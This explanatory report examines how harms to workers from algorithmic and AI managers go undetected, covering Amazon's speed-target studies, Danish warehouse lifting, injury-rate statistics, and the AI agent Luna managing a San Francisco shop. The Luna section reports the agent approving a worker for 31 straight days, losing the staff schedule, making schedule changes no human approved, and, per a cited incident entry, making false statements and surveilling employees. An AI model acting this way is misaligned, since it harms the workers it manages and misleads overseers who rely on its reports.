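# Finding unforeseen harms to workers from AI systems that manage them

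## AI managers and the path from an instruction to an injury record

An AI manager is software that assigns, schedules, paces, evaluates or disciplines workers. Researchers usually call the practice algorithmic management. It began with online platforms for taxi rides, food delivery and freelance work, and has since spread to warehouses, call centres, banks, hospitals and shops. AI managers range from a few lines of scheduling code to agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These agents can interview applicants, draw up rotas and send staff instructions.

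Such software can hurt people, for example by setting a pace that wears out their shoulders or by cutting the time they have to sleep between shifts. Employers and regulators have long counted injuries at work, but they can count an injury only after somebody has suffered it, recognised it and written it down. Other methods are meant to catch a new hazard sooner. Doctors report cases of disease that point to a hazard at work, safety staff track the conditions that come before accidents, workers complain, and planners try to imagine hazards in advance. All of these methods have difficulty with AI managers because the software can change from one month to the next, sometimes before the first injured worker has seen a doctor.

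### Rules, learned models and agents

These systems do the ordinary tasks of a supervisor. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a policy brief based on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, lists fifteen of them. Software may allocate shifts and tasks, match clients to workers and give instructions. It may log working time, speed, location, fatigue and the tone of phone calls. It may also set targets, run leaderboards, reward good performance or sanction poor performance. Tools for sanctions are less common than tools for rewards (14% versus 23% across the six countries).

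AI systems that perform the other functions often set the pace of work too, since a target or a countdown on a handheld scanner sets a speed even if nobody calls it that. *Towards AI-based and algorithmic worker management systems*, a leaflet from EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, cites a 2022 survey in which 52% of workers said digital technology determined how fast they worked.

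How a system reaches its decisions matters to anyone looking for harm. The simplest systems follow rules that a programmer wrote, such as alerting the supervisor if a worker logs no activity for ten minutes. *Algorithms and the future of work* (Howard, 2022), written by the director of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, contrasts hard-coded rules, which people must update by hand, with machine learning, in which the system derives its rules from data. Howard adds that some learning systems can change their decision logic while they run, which makes it hard for both designers and users to understand how they work.

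A language-model agent receives a goal in ordinary language and works out the steps itself. Some workplace products that use language models do less. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Burger King's owner was testing a headset assistant in 500 US restaurants. It talks to staff, alerts managers to low stock and tracks how friendly employees are to customers. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna has hired two full-time workers, Fortune (2026) reported in June. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported Luna's first firing. Luna recommended the firing, and humans reviewed it and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Luna also updated the employee handbook after observing an employee on a smartphone during a slow period, according to Moneywise. An investigator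 can look up a rule in a fixed program and the date somebody changed it, but an agent's instruction that led to an injury may exist only in a chat message or an earlier version of the handbook.

### How widespread they are

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is vary widely, mostly because researchers ask different people about different things. Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions, published the newest estimates in October in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), using survey data from 2024. Among EU employees, 19% said a computer program monitored their performance, 18% said one allocated their tasks and 10% said one determined their working hours. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a similar figure for tasks (21%) but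 a much higher one for schedules (24%).

EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, gives a figure of 42.3% of workers, drawn from the same 2024 survey that Eurofound used. Eurofound's three percentages add up to 47, so if 42.3% were their combined total, hardly anyone would be subject to two functions at once. The figure probably covers a wider range of tools. Estimates for firms vary even more. EPRS cites a survey that found algorithmic management in 14.5% of European firms, while the OECD puts adoption at 79% in four European countries, 90% in the United States and 40% in Japan. The OECD counts a firm as an adopter if it has any one of fifteen tools, including tools that only collect data. Worker surveys in the United States give less extreme figures. Equitable Growth (2024), a research organisation in Washington, surveyed nearly 1,300 workers and found that more than two-thirds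 reported automated monitoring, while automated management of tasks and schedules was less common.

None of these percentages covers only language-model agents, and several include software with no AI in it. This matters in practice because an investigator needs the number of people or hours exposed to turn a count of cases into a rate. For automated scheduling in Europe, estimates of that number from the two best surveys differ by a factor of more than two.

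### What a specification leaves out

A specification states, in writing or code, what a system should achieve, what it must avoid and what it measures. A simple scheduler's specification may be a page of requirements and a few thresholds, while an agent's may be a prompt, a list of limits and some kind of score.

Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, set out an unusually explicit one, for a "Manager Agent" that directs mixed teams of people and AI systems. The person in charge holds preferences, which the model represents as weights on such things as cost, speed and quality. The agent's reward is then, in outline:

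reward = bonus for finishing the work + weighted scores for time, cost and quality − penalties for broken constraints

Hard constraints must always hold, and breaking one can bring a large penalty. The agent may break soft constraints, but doing so also brings a penalty. The model stores each worker's capabilities, current assignments, availability and cost rate.

Nothing in that list represents tiredness or pain. A worker's sore shoulder might appear as slower output, a gap in availability, or perhaps a message in the chat history, and the reward would count the first two only as delay and expense. An employer could add a limit on lifting to the hard constraints, but someone has to think of it and the agent has to keep to it. When Masters and colleagues ran agents based on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, through 20 simulated workflows, the agents struggled to finish the work, respect the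 constraints and keep the running time down all at once.

Unforeseen harm means harm from a deployed system that its specification neither named nor measured. A harm can count as unforeseen even if an employee had worried about it. In the simplest case, nobody thought of it. For example, a program designed to shorten walking distances may keep one person at the same low shelves for hours, and its designers never considered the bending this requires.

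In other cases, somebody raised a harm, such as stress, but nobody quantified it. Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues (2026) write in *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work*, an editorial on a review of 39 studies, that the field lacks standardised and validated tools for assessing how intensely software manages people and with what effect, particularly in traditional workplaces. An employer who takes the risk seriously therefore still has no agreed measure to write into the specification.

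A specification can also be adequate at first and go out of date. Managers may apply a work rate that suited a young summer crew to older permanent staff, or start using a route planner to rank drivers. In both cases, users disregard an algorithm's limits or underlying assumptions, which Howard counts among the main origins of risk.

Early warning is of little use against harm that an employer knew about and accepted for the sake of output. Preventing that harm takes a decision to stop, or a law that compels one. Known and unforeseen harms can look alike from outside, since the specification may omit either, but dates help to separate them. *Artificial intelligence for worker management* (Reinhold, Järvis and colleagues, 2022), a report for EU-OSHA, already lists faster and denser work as one of the most frequently reported risks of these systems, and musculoskeletal disorders as a possible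 consequence. In the OECD survey, 27% of the managers who use such tools saw inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health. A company that speeds up a warehouse in late 2026 therefore cannot easily call the resulting back injuries unforeseen. It might fairly use that word for a pattern of injury that nobody had described, or for one that appears only when two systems act on the same worker.

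### One instruction, followed through

Suppose a warehouse's AI manager raises the picking rate, the number of items a worker must take from the shelves each hour, from 100 to 120. The worker now has 30 seconds for each item instead of 36, and makes 900 reaches instead of 750 over seven and a half working hours.

Before the change goes live, the only available method is a foresight exercise, which is a structured attempt to imagine future hazards. It can involve scanning for trends, writing scenarios, consulting expert panels or analysing how the system could do damage. Often nobody will run one, because the change is a single number in a settings file.

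Exposure begins on the first shift. In the usual course EU-OSHA describes, workers under pressure from such systems may skip the breaks they need and become stressed and exhausted, and exhausted people have more accidents and develop more muscle and joint disorders. Reinhold and colleagues use the term "margin of manoeuvre" for a worker's room to vary how they work so that they can meet a target without harming their health. A picker who has time to fetch a step or change hands at 100 picks an hour may not have it at 120. The AI manager's logs contain signs of this, such as missed breaks and shrinking gaps between tasks. Any of these could serve as a leading indicator, a measure of conditions or actions that come before harm. The company loses this information if it deletes the logs, keeps only daily averages or fails to note when the rate changed. Post-deployment monitoring, the measurement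 of an AI system and its effects once it is in real use, can also start here if it covers the pickers as well as the software's accuracy. Looking for harm this early will produce many false alarms, because most missed breaks injure nobody.

Strain and near misses come next. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when a tired picker drops a crate beside a colleague's foot. Nobody fills in an injury form because nobody is hurt. Workers' reports are the main source of information at this stage, but the new rate leaves workers no time to file voluntary ones. A report or pattern that suggests a new, unconfirmed harm is called a signal.

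Some weeks later the picker's shoulder aches at night. The picker may blame age or weekend football, keep quiet for fear of a lower score, or resign. If the picker resigns, the evidence is lost and the health of the remaining crew makes the job look safer than it is. Workers' reports and symptom surveys can still catch the problem, but whoever collects them needs a case definition, which states the criteria for counting a report as an instance of the harm. An example is "shoulder pain on three or more days in a week, in someone who picked for at least 20 hours". If the definition is modelled on familiar injuries, reports of a new kind of injury won't be counted.

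If the picker seeks treatment, the doctor sees a shoulder problem but may not ask about the job, and is unlikely to know that the rate went up in March. Sentinel surveillance uses information from this step, chiefly clinicians' reports and compensation claims. A sentinel event is a case of illness, injury or death that signals a failure of prevention and calls for investigation. One well-described case can be enough to start an inquiry, but only if somebody connects the condition with the work.

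The employer's record comes next, and it doesn't have to include every injury. In the United States, an employer must generally log a work-related injury if it leads to death, days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer, loss of consciousness, or medical treatment beyond first aid. A cold pack and an ordinary painkiller count as first aid, so the employer normally doesn't have to log a picker's shoulder injury if the picker needs nothing more and stays on full duties. The employer may also conclude that the injury did not come from work. A log entry gives the person, the date, the place, the part of the body and a short description. The standard form has no field for the software version or the work rate in force that day.

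Finally, statistical offices combine such records into published rates, usually by industry and year. An injury rate is a lagging indicator, meaning that it measures harm after it has happened. By the time the rate is published, the picker's shoulder injury is one of many thousands of cases from warehouses with different software, and the AI manager may have raised its target from 120 items an hour to 130.

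### Psychological and scheduling harms

An AI manager's instructions can also lead to exhaustion and anxiety, but these tend not to reach the employer's injury records. US employers do not have to record a mental illness unless the worker volunteers an opinion from a qualified health professional that it is work-related. The harm is more likely to show up as sick leave, resignations and prescriptions, none of which shows that software was involved.

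Eurofound reports that employees under algorithmic management more often experience job strain, meaning that their job demands more than they have the resources to meet. Performance monitoring appears to make the effects of existing strain slightly worse. Monitored employees in strained jobs report more exhaustion and more conflict between work and family than either factor alone would predict. These are associations from a single round of interviews, and workplaces that were already strained may be the ones that buy monitoring software. Bowdler and colleagues call for studies that follow workers over time, which could show which came first. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) found that some combinations of monitoring and management functions had no significant implications for working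 conditions, while the full set was associated with generally worse conditions. An investigator who treats all AI managers alike could therefore miss a harm specific to one function.

Scheduling can harm workers through short nights between shifts, late changes, too few paid hours or, on platforms, unpaid waiting time. In Eurofound's data, job strain is most strongly associated with automated scheduling and performance monitoring, and least with automated task allocation. The AI manager may have a nearly complete record of the exposure, including every shift it offered, moved or cancelled, but the harm happens at home or on the road. If a worker closes a shop at midnight and crashes while driving back to open it at six, the crash will not normally appear in a US employer's injury log, because the log excludes injuries from ordinary commuting.

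## How harms from managing software have come to light

Public information on four cases is detailed enough to show what the software was meant to do, who noticed the harm, what data they used and how late they noticed it. Three cases come from warehouses, and the fourth comes from Andon Market, the San Francisco shop where the agent Luna managed staff.

### Amazon's speed targets

Software in Amazon's US warehouses times workers throughout their shifts. In jobs with numeric targets, such as picking and packing, it ranks workers by how many items they process and automatically sends written warnings to the slowest 5%. Further warnings can lead to dismissal.

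The fullest account of what Amazon knew about these targets and injuries is *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Amazon gave the committee only eight internal documents on the subject. The staff learned of the two main studies, Project Soteria and Project Elderwand, from an Amazon employee's testimony in a Washington state case.

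Amazon began Project Soteria to find out why its total injury rate had dropped 40% below its 2019 level in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. The company had changed several rules at almost the same time. It stopped monitoring work rates in early March 2020, suspended speed warnings two weeks later and allowed unlimited unpaid time off until May. The Soteria team collected more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. It then estimated how much each of 42 variables, including customer demand, weight lifted and disciplinary warnings, had contributed to the drop in injuries.

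The team found that injury risk rose with the number of items a worker handled per hour and with the total weight lifted. In some facilities, a worker's risk doubled after a first speed warning and more than doubled after a second. The team suggested that stress and fear of dismissal explained the link, and concluded that suspending the warnings had helped reduce injuries. For an average full-time employee, every 15 additional hours of flexible time off seemed to lower the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

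Safety specialists already knew that fast, repetitive lifting injures people. The possible effect of the warnings was less obvious, because an engineer inspecting a picking station would see the picker reaching and lifting but not the warning the picker had received the day before. Amazon's analysts could see this possible effect because they had warnings and injuries in the same dataset, and because the company had temporarily switched the warnings off.

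The data do not establish cause and effect. A worker who is already in pain may slow down, receive a warning and only then report the injury. The pandemic also changed many things in the warehouses at once, and 42 variables may not capture all of them.

The team recommended keeping the warnings suspended while it studied them further, and testing more generous time off at some sites. Amazon's leadership turned down both ideas and asked for proposals that would not slow the work. In August 2020 the team suggested warning the slowest 3% of workers instead of 5%. Amazon made that change in October and later went back to 5%.

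Between April and June 2021, the company also tested job rotation at a warehouse in Washington state. Musculoskeletal disorders fell by half when pickers spent at least a quarter of the shift on another job. Picking slowed from 300 to 260 items an hour at first, but by the end of the trial it was faster than at the start. These results are encouraging, but in a three-month trial at one site, a small change in the number of injuries can produce a large percentage change.

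In 2022 the Soteria team proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds between the shelves that robots bring to a picker's station. Leadership asked another internal group, Core AI, to check Soteria's analysis. Core AI found no statistically significant causal effect of speed on injuries. In its data, workers who averaged 250 items an hour had just over half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some workers were frailer, which made them both slower and more easily hurt.

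Core AI's report lists serious limits. The group had data on how fast people worked but not on how fast Amazon expected them to work. It also couldn't follow individuals over time, so a picker who had slowed down because of a sore back would look like a slow worker who then got injured. Comparing fast workers with slow ones is weak evidence of what happens when an employer raises the target for all of them. Core AI assessed only the proposal to slow the shelves, but one of its members later disputed the finding about warnings and testified that Soteria had not controlled for other causes. The committee could not check either team's results because Amazon did not provide the underlying data.

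Project Elderwand, which began around 2021, studied the lower backs of pickers in robotic warehouses. The team set an upper limit of 1,940 repetitions in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour excluding breaks. Pickers averaged 2,398 a shift, and at some sites they could exceed 3,000. The team estimated that keeping to the limit would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%.

This estimate looks unreliable. Reducing picks from 2,398 to 1,940 is itself a 19.1% cut, so the team may have assumed that risk falls in proportion to repetitions. Elderwand's document also says that injury risk rises by 0.7% to 0.9% for every additional 100 items. If those are relative increases, the limit would lower the risk by only 3% or 4%.

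To enforce the limit, the team proposed software that would stop assigning items to anyone working too fast and tell them to take a break. Amazon approved a preliminary trial, which the team had said would be too small to show any effect on disorders. Amazon now says the trial showed that the intervention was ineffective. An Amazon witness in the Washington case said the software sampled people's work in a way that could not enforce the limit. The trial therefore seems to have shown that the software failed to enforce the limit, and it left open whether fewer repetitions would have prevented back disorders.

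Amazon also rejects Soteria as outdated, inaccurate and never used. The claim that it was never used is hard to reconcile with the October 2020 change to the warning threshold, which matched the team's proposal. Amazon argues more broadly that its deliveries have become faster while its injury rates have fallen. But it attributes the faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers, so the trend provides little evidence about how having to pick faster affects workers.

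Courts and regulators have not resolved the matter. Washington state's labour department had cited Amazon for unsafe conditions, but a judge dismissed the citations in 2024. According to Amazon, the judge ruled that the department had not shown that the pace of work was hazardous. The Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports that a state appeals board upheld the dismissal of four citations that October and that the department planned to go to court.

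In December 2024 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) settled its own ergonomics cases against Amazon. The US Department of Labor announced that Amazon would pay $145,000 and assess ergonomic risks at its sites every year, or sooner if a change increased the risk. The two sides would also meet twice a year to discuss leading and lagging indicators. Amazon stresses that OSHA withdrew all but one of the ergonomic citations. The agreement was for two years, so it is due to end around now.

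Newer injury figures can also be read in two ways. Amazon reports that its recordable injury rate in US warehousing fell 16% in 2025 and 39% over six years, while the rate of injuries that led to lost working time did not change in 2025. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, puts Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 at nearly twice that of other warehouses. It also found that 38% of Amazon's US workers were at facilities where the recordable rate had risen since 2023. A company-wide average can fall while a new target is hurting people at particular sites. Workers sometimes have to raise such local problems themselves. The Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* describes how union members at a New York warehouse won a state investigation after injuries there.

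Amazon's analysts took about five months to link the suspended warnings to the drop in injuries. The Senate committee published the analysts' findings more than four years later.

### Robots and minor injuries

In Amazon's robotic warehouses, robots bring the shelves to the picker. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes research by Brad Greenwood and colleagues that found 40% fewer severe injuries at robotic sites than at traditional ones, but 77% more non-severe injuries.

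To understand this pattern, the researchers analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People who worked alongside robots described the job as "not physically exhausting" and better than work at an older site. They also described much higher targets, in some cases two or three times the pick rate at sites without robots. A plausible explanation is that the robots removed some of the heavier strain, but workers had to spend the time saved on more reaching to meet the targets. If so, the harm came from the combination of robots and targets, and someone reviewing only the robots' safety could have missed it.

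The posts are limited as evidence because people who write about their employer online may be unusually angry or keen, and a post rarely shows whether its author was injured. The comparison between sites also needs care. Amazon chose where to install robots, so robotic and traditional warehouses may differ in age, size or the goods they handle.

Other figures conflict on whether injury rates are higher or lower at Amazon's robotic facilities. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, cites an earlier Strategic Organizing Center report that found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at these facilities in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at Amazon's other facilities. Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable injuries and injuries that led to time off work. The figures cover different years and may be based on different definitions of a serious injury.

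Suppose the 40% decrease in severe injuries and the 77% increase in non-severe ones apply to all recordable injuries. The total would then be lower at robotic sites only if severe injuries at traditional sites outnumbered non-severe ones by nearly two to one. An investigator who looked only at severe injuries would see an improvement even if the total were higher.

The split also took a long time to emerge. OnLabor mentions a robotic warehouse that recorded 422 injuries in 2018, and George Mason University described the research seven years later.

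Evidence on monitoring outside Amazon is more limited. In Equitable Growth's survey of US workers, those under more electronic monitoring also reported injuries more often. As with Eurofound's figures on job strain, this association does not show which came first. Each worker also reported both the monitoring and the injuries, so their view of the job may have coloured both answers. Still, a survey can pick up injuries missing from employers' logs.

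### Uneven lifting in Danish warehouses

In many warehouses that supply shops, a headset tells each picker what to fetch next. Bláfoss, Andersen and colleagues (2025) write in *When the manager is an algorithm* that, in Denmark, this way of managing spreads the lifting unevenly and raises the risk of low-back pain for those who lift the most.

The evidence on pain comes from 85 workers at ten warehouse sites, who answered questionnaires by text message before and after work for three weeks. The researchers matched the answers to company records of how much each person had lifted that day. Workers lifted 1,667 kg a day on average, but daily totals ranged from nothing to almost 10,000 kg. After days when they lifted at least 5,000 kg, workers rated their low-back pain 1.26 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 than after days when they lifted less than 500 kg. The difference was still nearly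 one point the next morning.

A one-point rise in back pain would seldom send anyone to a doctor or appear in an injury log. The researchers could detect it because they asked the same people every day and had a measure of exposure that did not depend on memory. The companies already had the lifting data but did not ask workers about pain each day.

The evidence linking the pain to the software is weaker than the evidence linking it to lifting. The researchers did not compare headset instructions with another way of assigning work, and a human foreman might have distributed the loads just as badly. Only 50 of the 941 recorded workdays were in the heaviest-load group. Pain did not increase steadily with load, and lifting was not clearly associated with bodily fatigue. Site managers also supplied the phone numbers of employees who were willing to take part, which may have kept out some of the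 unhappiest workers.

Bláfoss and colleagues have since designed the "Ergorithm", a change to the software intended to share out the lifting more evenly. It scores each pallet from 0 to 1, with low scores for, say, lighter goods spread over a longer distance and high scores for heavier goods close together. The software then alternates pallets scoring above and below 0.5 to keep each worker's average near the middle. In preliminary simulations, workers' daily loads became more equal and productivity did not fall. The simulations could not show whether the change would reduce back pain.

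Warehouse workers liked the idea but worried about meeting their performance targets. They also disagreed with the researchers about what makes a good pallet, apparently because they were thinking of the targets and the researchers of physical strain. A worker with a target to meet may therefore prefer the assignment that is harder on the body. The researchers collected their last questionnaires in March 2022 and presented the redesign three and a half years later, in September 2025.

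Workers can also welcome an algorithm for reasons unrelated to strain. In 2022, Bai, Dai and colleagues published a 15-day field experiment in an Alibaba warehouse. Half of the workers received their picking lists from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm, and the other half from a human distributor. The same rule produced the lists for both groups, but the workers who used the machine thought the process was fairer and picked about 16% to 18% more efficiently.

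This is good evidence that software can improve how workers feel about the way an employer hands out tasks, since workers were randomly assigned to deal with it, but it isn't evidence about injuries. Faster picking usually means more reaches in a shift, so the group that felt more fairly treated may also have strained their shoulders more, which a satisfaction survey alone would not have shown.

### A month without a day off at Andon Market

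Luna had much looser instructions than a warehouse system. Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, gave the agent a lease and a budget and told it to make a profit, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* puts the budget at $100,000 and says Luna could schedule shifts and make day-to-day management decisions.

An employee asked to work every day of May 2026. Luna reportedly approved the request, and people then had to reverse the approval. No injury has come to light, so the episode is closer to a near miss. Unlike in the warehouse cases, nobody was pushing the employee to do more, and an agent that tries to be accommodating while keeping a shop open has little reason to refuse such a request.

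California's Labor Code entitles employees to one day's rest in seven and forbids employers to "cause" them to work more than six days in seven. It exempts people who work short hours, broadly up to 30 hours a week or six hours a day. An employer may also postpone rest days when the job reasonably requires it, but the employee must get them within the same calendar month, which is impossible for someone who works all 31 days of May.

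The code does not expressly cover employees who volunteer to work on their day of rest, but the California Supreme Court addressed them in *Mendoza v. Nordstrom* in 2017. It held that an employer may let someone give up a day of rest if that person knows about the right and the employer does nothing to encourage the choice. The legality of Luna's approval therefore depended on the employee's hours and on what the employee knew, and a request for more shifts might not mention either. Even a lawful schedule of this kind could leave someone exhausted by the third week.

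Accounts differ on how closely people supervised the rota. Co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that Andon Labs' agents run businesses and pass government labour inspections without a human decision-maker. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, mentions employee schedule changes that no human approved beforehand. In an interview with Sherwood News, the agent listed large purchases, policy changes and changes to opening hours as matters for the board to approve, but did not list individual rotas.

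Luna's descriptions of its own supervision are weak evidence. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that the agent made false statements and monitored employees. However, Luna's descriptions are consistent with Ynet's report, citing Time, that managers at the company intervene only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. That policy works only if somebody sees the decision in time and recognises what is wrong with it.

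Luna also lost the staff schedule the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee about it, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. A manager that cannot reliably find last week's schedule may not notice that someone has worked ten days in a row, even if its instructions limit consecutive workdays.

The Hustle reports that employees and Andon Labs described the company's AI bosses as "kind, but sometimes dumb". Monitoring for signs of harsh management, such as missed targets and disciplinary messages, would not have revealed the problem with the May schedule, but counting consecutive working days would have.

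People caught the problem within weeks because the shop had opened only in April and they had very few employees to watch. An agent that managed rotas for a thousand shops could approve the same kind of request many times before anyone happened to read one.

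## Why injury rates reveal new harms late

Amazon's Soteria analysts were trying to explain a large drop in injuries, and they had data on hundreds of thousands of employees. Most people who look for harm from an AI manager will have far fewer injuries to study and a smaller change to find. At a single warehouse, random variation in injury counts can hide a serious rise for a year or more. Employers' records also omit many of the injuries that an AI manager is most likely to cause.

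### Who counts injuries, and when

The usual US measure is the total recordable incident rate, which covers work-related illnesses as well as injuries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm's Incidence Rate for Safety Management* gives the formula:

rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

If 100 people each work 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, they work 200,000 hours in total, so the rate is roughly the number of cases per 100 full-time workers in a year. The hours exclude holidays and sick leave but cover everyone employed at the site, whether or not software manages them.

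Employers log injuries themselves. They must enter a recordable case within seven days of learning of it, and they total the log at the end of the year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics then surveys a sample of workplaces, about 250,000 according to the National Academies' *A Smarter National Surveillance System for Occupational Safety and Health* (2018). Employers must also report the worst cases to OSHA more quickly. They have eight hours to report a death, and 24 hours to report a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye.

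National figures take much longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026), released on 18 November, covers 2025, so an injury from early January 2025 took more than 22 months to appear. A government shutdown delayed the previous year's figures until January 2026 (Mehta, 2026, *Fatal and Nonfatal Injuries at Longtime Low, 2026 BLS Report Reveals*). Details of how people got hurt in 2025 and 2026 will not be published until 2027.

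An employer can calculate its own injury rate at any time, so these delays mainly affect regulators, unions and researchers. The employer's difficulty is having so few cases to work with.

### How chance hides a rise

Suppose a warehouse has 500 full-time workers, who work 1,000,000 hours a year, and a long-run rate of 5 recordable cases per 100 full-time workers a year. It can expect 25 cases a year, but the actual number will vary even if nothing at the site changes. Statisticians usually describe such counts with the Poisson distribution, which applies to rare events that happen independently. Its typical spread is the square root of the average, here 5, so a year with 20 or 30 cases would be unremarkable.

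Now suppose the AI manager raises the pace and the true risk goes up by 30%, so the expected number of cases becomes 32.5. A safety analyst who will accept a false alarm in at most one out of 20 years when the risk hasn't changed (a one-sided 5% test) needs a count of at least 34 to conclude that risk has risen. The new total will reach 34 only about 42% of the time, so the analyst will miss the rise more often than not. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real change the power of the test, and it depends heavily on the number of cases.

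| Period and workforce | Expected cases before | Expected after a 30% rise | Count needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter, one site | 6.25 | 8.1 | 12 | 12% |
| One year, one site | 25 | 32.5 | 34 | 42% |
| Two years, one site | 50 | 65 | 63 | 61% |
| Four years, one site | 100 | 130 | 118 | 86% |
| One month, 100 such sites | 208 | 271 | 233 | 99% |

These figures make a rise at a single site look easier to detect than it is, because they assume the analyst knows the long-run rate exactly. If the only baseline is last year's 25 cases, this year's count has to reach 40 to pass the same test. The rise may also affect only some of the staff. If the new pace applies to 100 pickers who previously had five of the site's 25 cases, a 30% increase in their risk adds 1.5 cases a year. The site's total would then trigger an alarm about 9% of the time. Counting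 the pickers separately raises the chance to only 12%.

For small workplaces, OSHA (2016) suggests combining cases and hours from several years, for example three. This gives a steadier rate, but workers stay exposed while the years accumulate. The analyst could instead accept more false alarms. Investigating whenever the count reaches 30 would catch the 30% rise about 69% of the time, but it would also raise a false alarm in nearly one in five years when the risk had not changed. The extra false alarms may be acceptable if an investigation means a few days of watching people work and asking about pain.

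If a company made the same change at 100 similar warehouses at once, a month's injury data would almost certainly be enough to reveal a new harm. However, the National Academies noted that neither employers' official records nor the national survey combined injuries across a company's sites, so outsiders have to add up the figures themselves.

### A year without a severe injury

Counts are even less informative for severe injuries. Suppose the same warehouse averages one amputation or similar injury every two years. The chance of a year with none is 61% if the risk stays the same and 37% if it doubles. If a manager initially thought the new software was equally likely to have doubled the risk or left it unchanged, a year without such an injury should lower their estimate of the chance of a doubling only from 50% to 38%.

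After a year with no severe injuries, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is still about three a year, six times the old average. Ruling out a doubling at that level of confidence would take three years without a severe injury. An alarm at the 5% significance level would be triggered only by at least three severe injuries in one year, and a doubled risk would produce that many only 8% of the time.

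The circumstances of individual cases can be more useful than the number of cases. In 2015, OSHA's Atlanta office noticed repeated reports of supermarket and restaurant workers losing fingertips in food slicers. The office could tell from the reports which machine was involved, so it warned employers across the region. The National Academies describe this as a benefit of the 24-hour reporting rule.

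### How random are real injury rates?

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examines 15 years of monthly recordable rates from ten construction companies. The team, from the Construction Safety Research Alliance, an industry-funded research group at the University of Colorado, fitted models to each company's past rates and checked how well they predicted later ones. The best model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, and the team concluded that the rate is 96% to 98% random. Past rates became a reasonable guide to future ones only with at least 100 months of data, or more than eight years.

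That percentage is easy to misread, because a model can fail to predict exact figures even when real differences in risk explain much of the variation between sites. At a warehouse that averages 25 cases a year, someone who guessed 25 every year would be right only about 8% of the time. The paper's figure for its data, 3.26 trillion hours of work, also looks wrong, since it implies about 109 million full-time workers at ten companies. The correct figure may be 3.26 billion.

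The paper's confidence intervals don't depend on that figure, and they are consistent with the warehouse example. For a rate of 5 over a million hours, the paper gives a range of 3.39 to 7.38, which includes the rate of 6.5 that a 30% rise would produce. These intervals assume that the risk is the same in every hour and that injuries are independent. An AI manager that speeds up a whole warehouse before a holiday breaks both assumptions. Injuries would cluster, and the count could vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts.

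Many safety professionals welcomed the study, but its finding that recordable rates have no association with deaths is open to dispute. In *Take with a large pinch of salt*, Cooper cites evidence from Australian mining and the oil industry that supports this finding, but also research on US mines in which earlier injury figures did predict deaths. Cooper considers the question unsettled. One of the US mining studies covered more than 25,000 establishments, so it may have detected a pattern that could not be seen in data from ten companies.

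Hallowell and colleagues also advise against using the rate to judge whether a safety measure works. This is sound advice for a single site but too strict for the largest employers. By their figures, the range around a rate of 5 narrows to between 4.73 and 5.28 after 50 million hours of work, which 25,000 full-time workers complete in a year.

### Injuries missing from the record

The arithmetic so far depends on employers recording every case they should. Researchers test whether they do by looking for the same injuries in two sets of records, usually the national survey and workers' compensation claims. The National Academies cite estimates that between 20% and 70% of cases are missing. The range is wide partly because the records are hard to match. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* notes that the two systems follow different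 rules and that some studies could compare no more than about a quarter of the survey's cases. It adds that other research found only a small undercount.

Some of the best evidence comes from Washington state, where *Establishment Characteristics in Injury Underreporting* (Wuellner, Adams and Bonauto, 2016) linked nine years of claims to the survey. The survey included about 70% of the claims that belonged in it, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses Data Quality Research*. The share was 73% at workplaces with 250 to 999 employees and 86% at larger ones, according to the bureau's *Percentage of claims reported in the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*. This comparison leaves out injuries for which nobody filed a claim.

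If the share of injuries that go unrecorded stays constant, the trend in the recorded rate can still be right. A change in that share is more dangerous because it can cancel out a change in injuries. Suppose the warehouse recorded 73% of its injuries before the pace of work went up and 56% afterwards. A 30% rise in injuries would leave the recorded rate almost unchanged. The AI manager could itself cause the drop in recording if workers had less time to report injuries or feared that reporting them would hurt their scores.

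Hospital data suggest that employers' records can also be misleading about long-term trends. The national survey shows injury rates falling since the early 1990s, but rates based on emergency-department visits began to fall only much later, according to the National Academies. Researchers who followed up injured workers from the hospital data found that the employers had known about the injuries.

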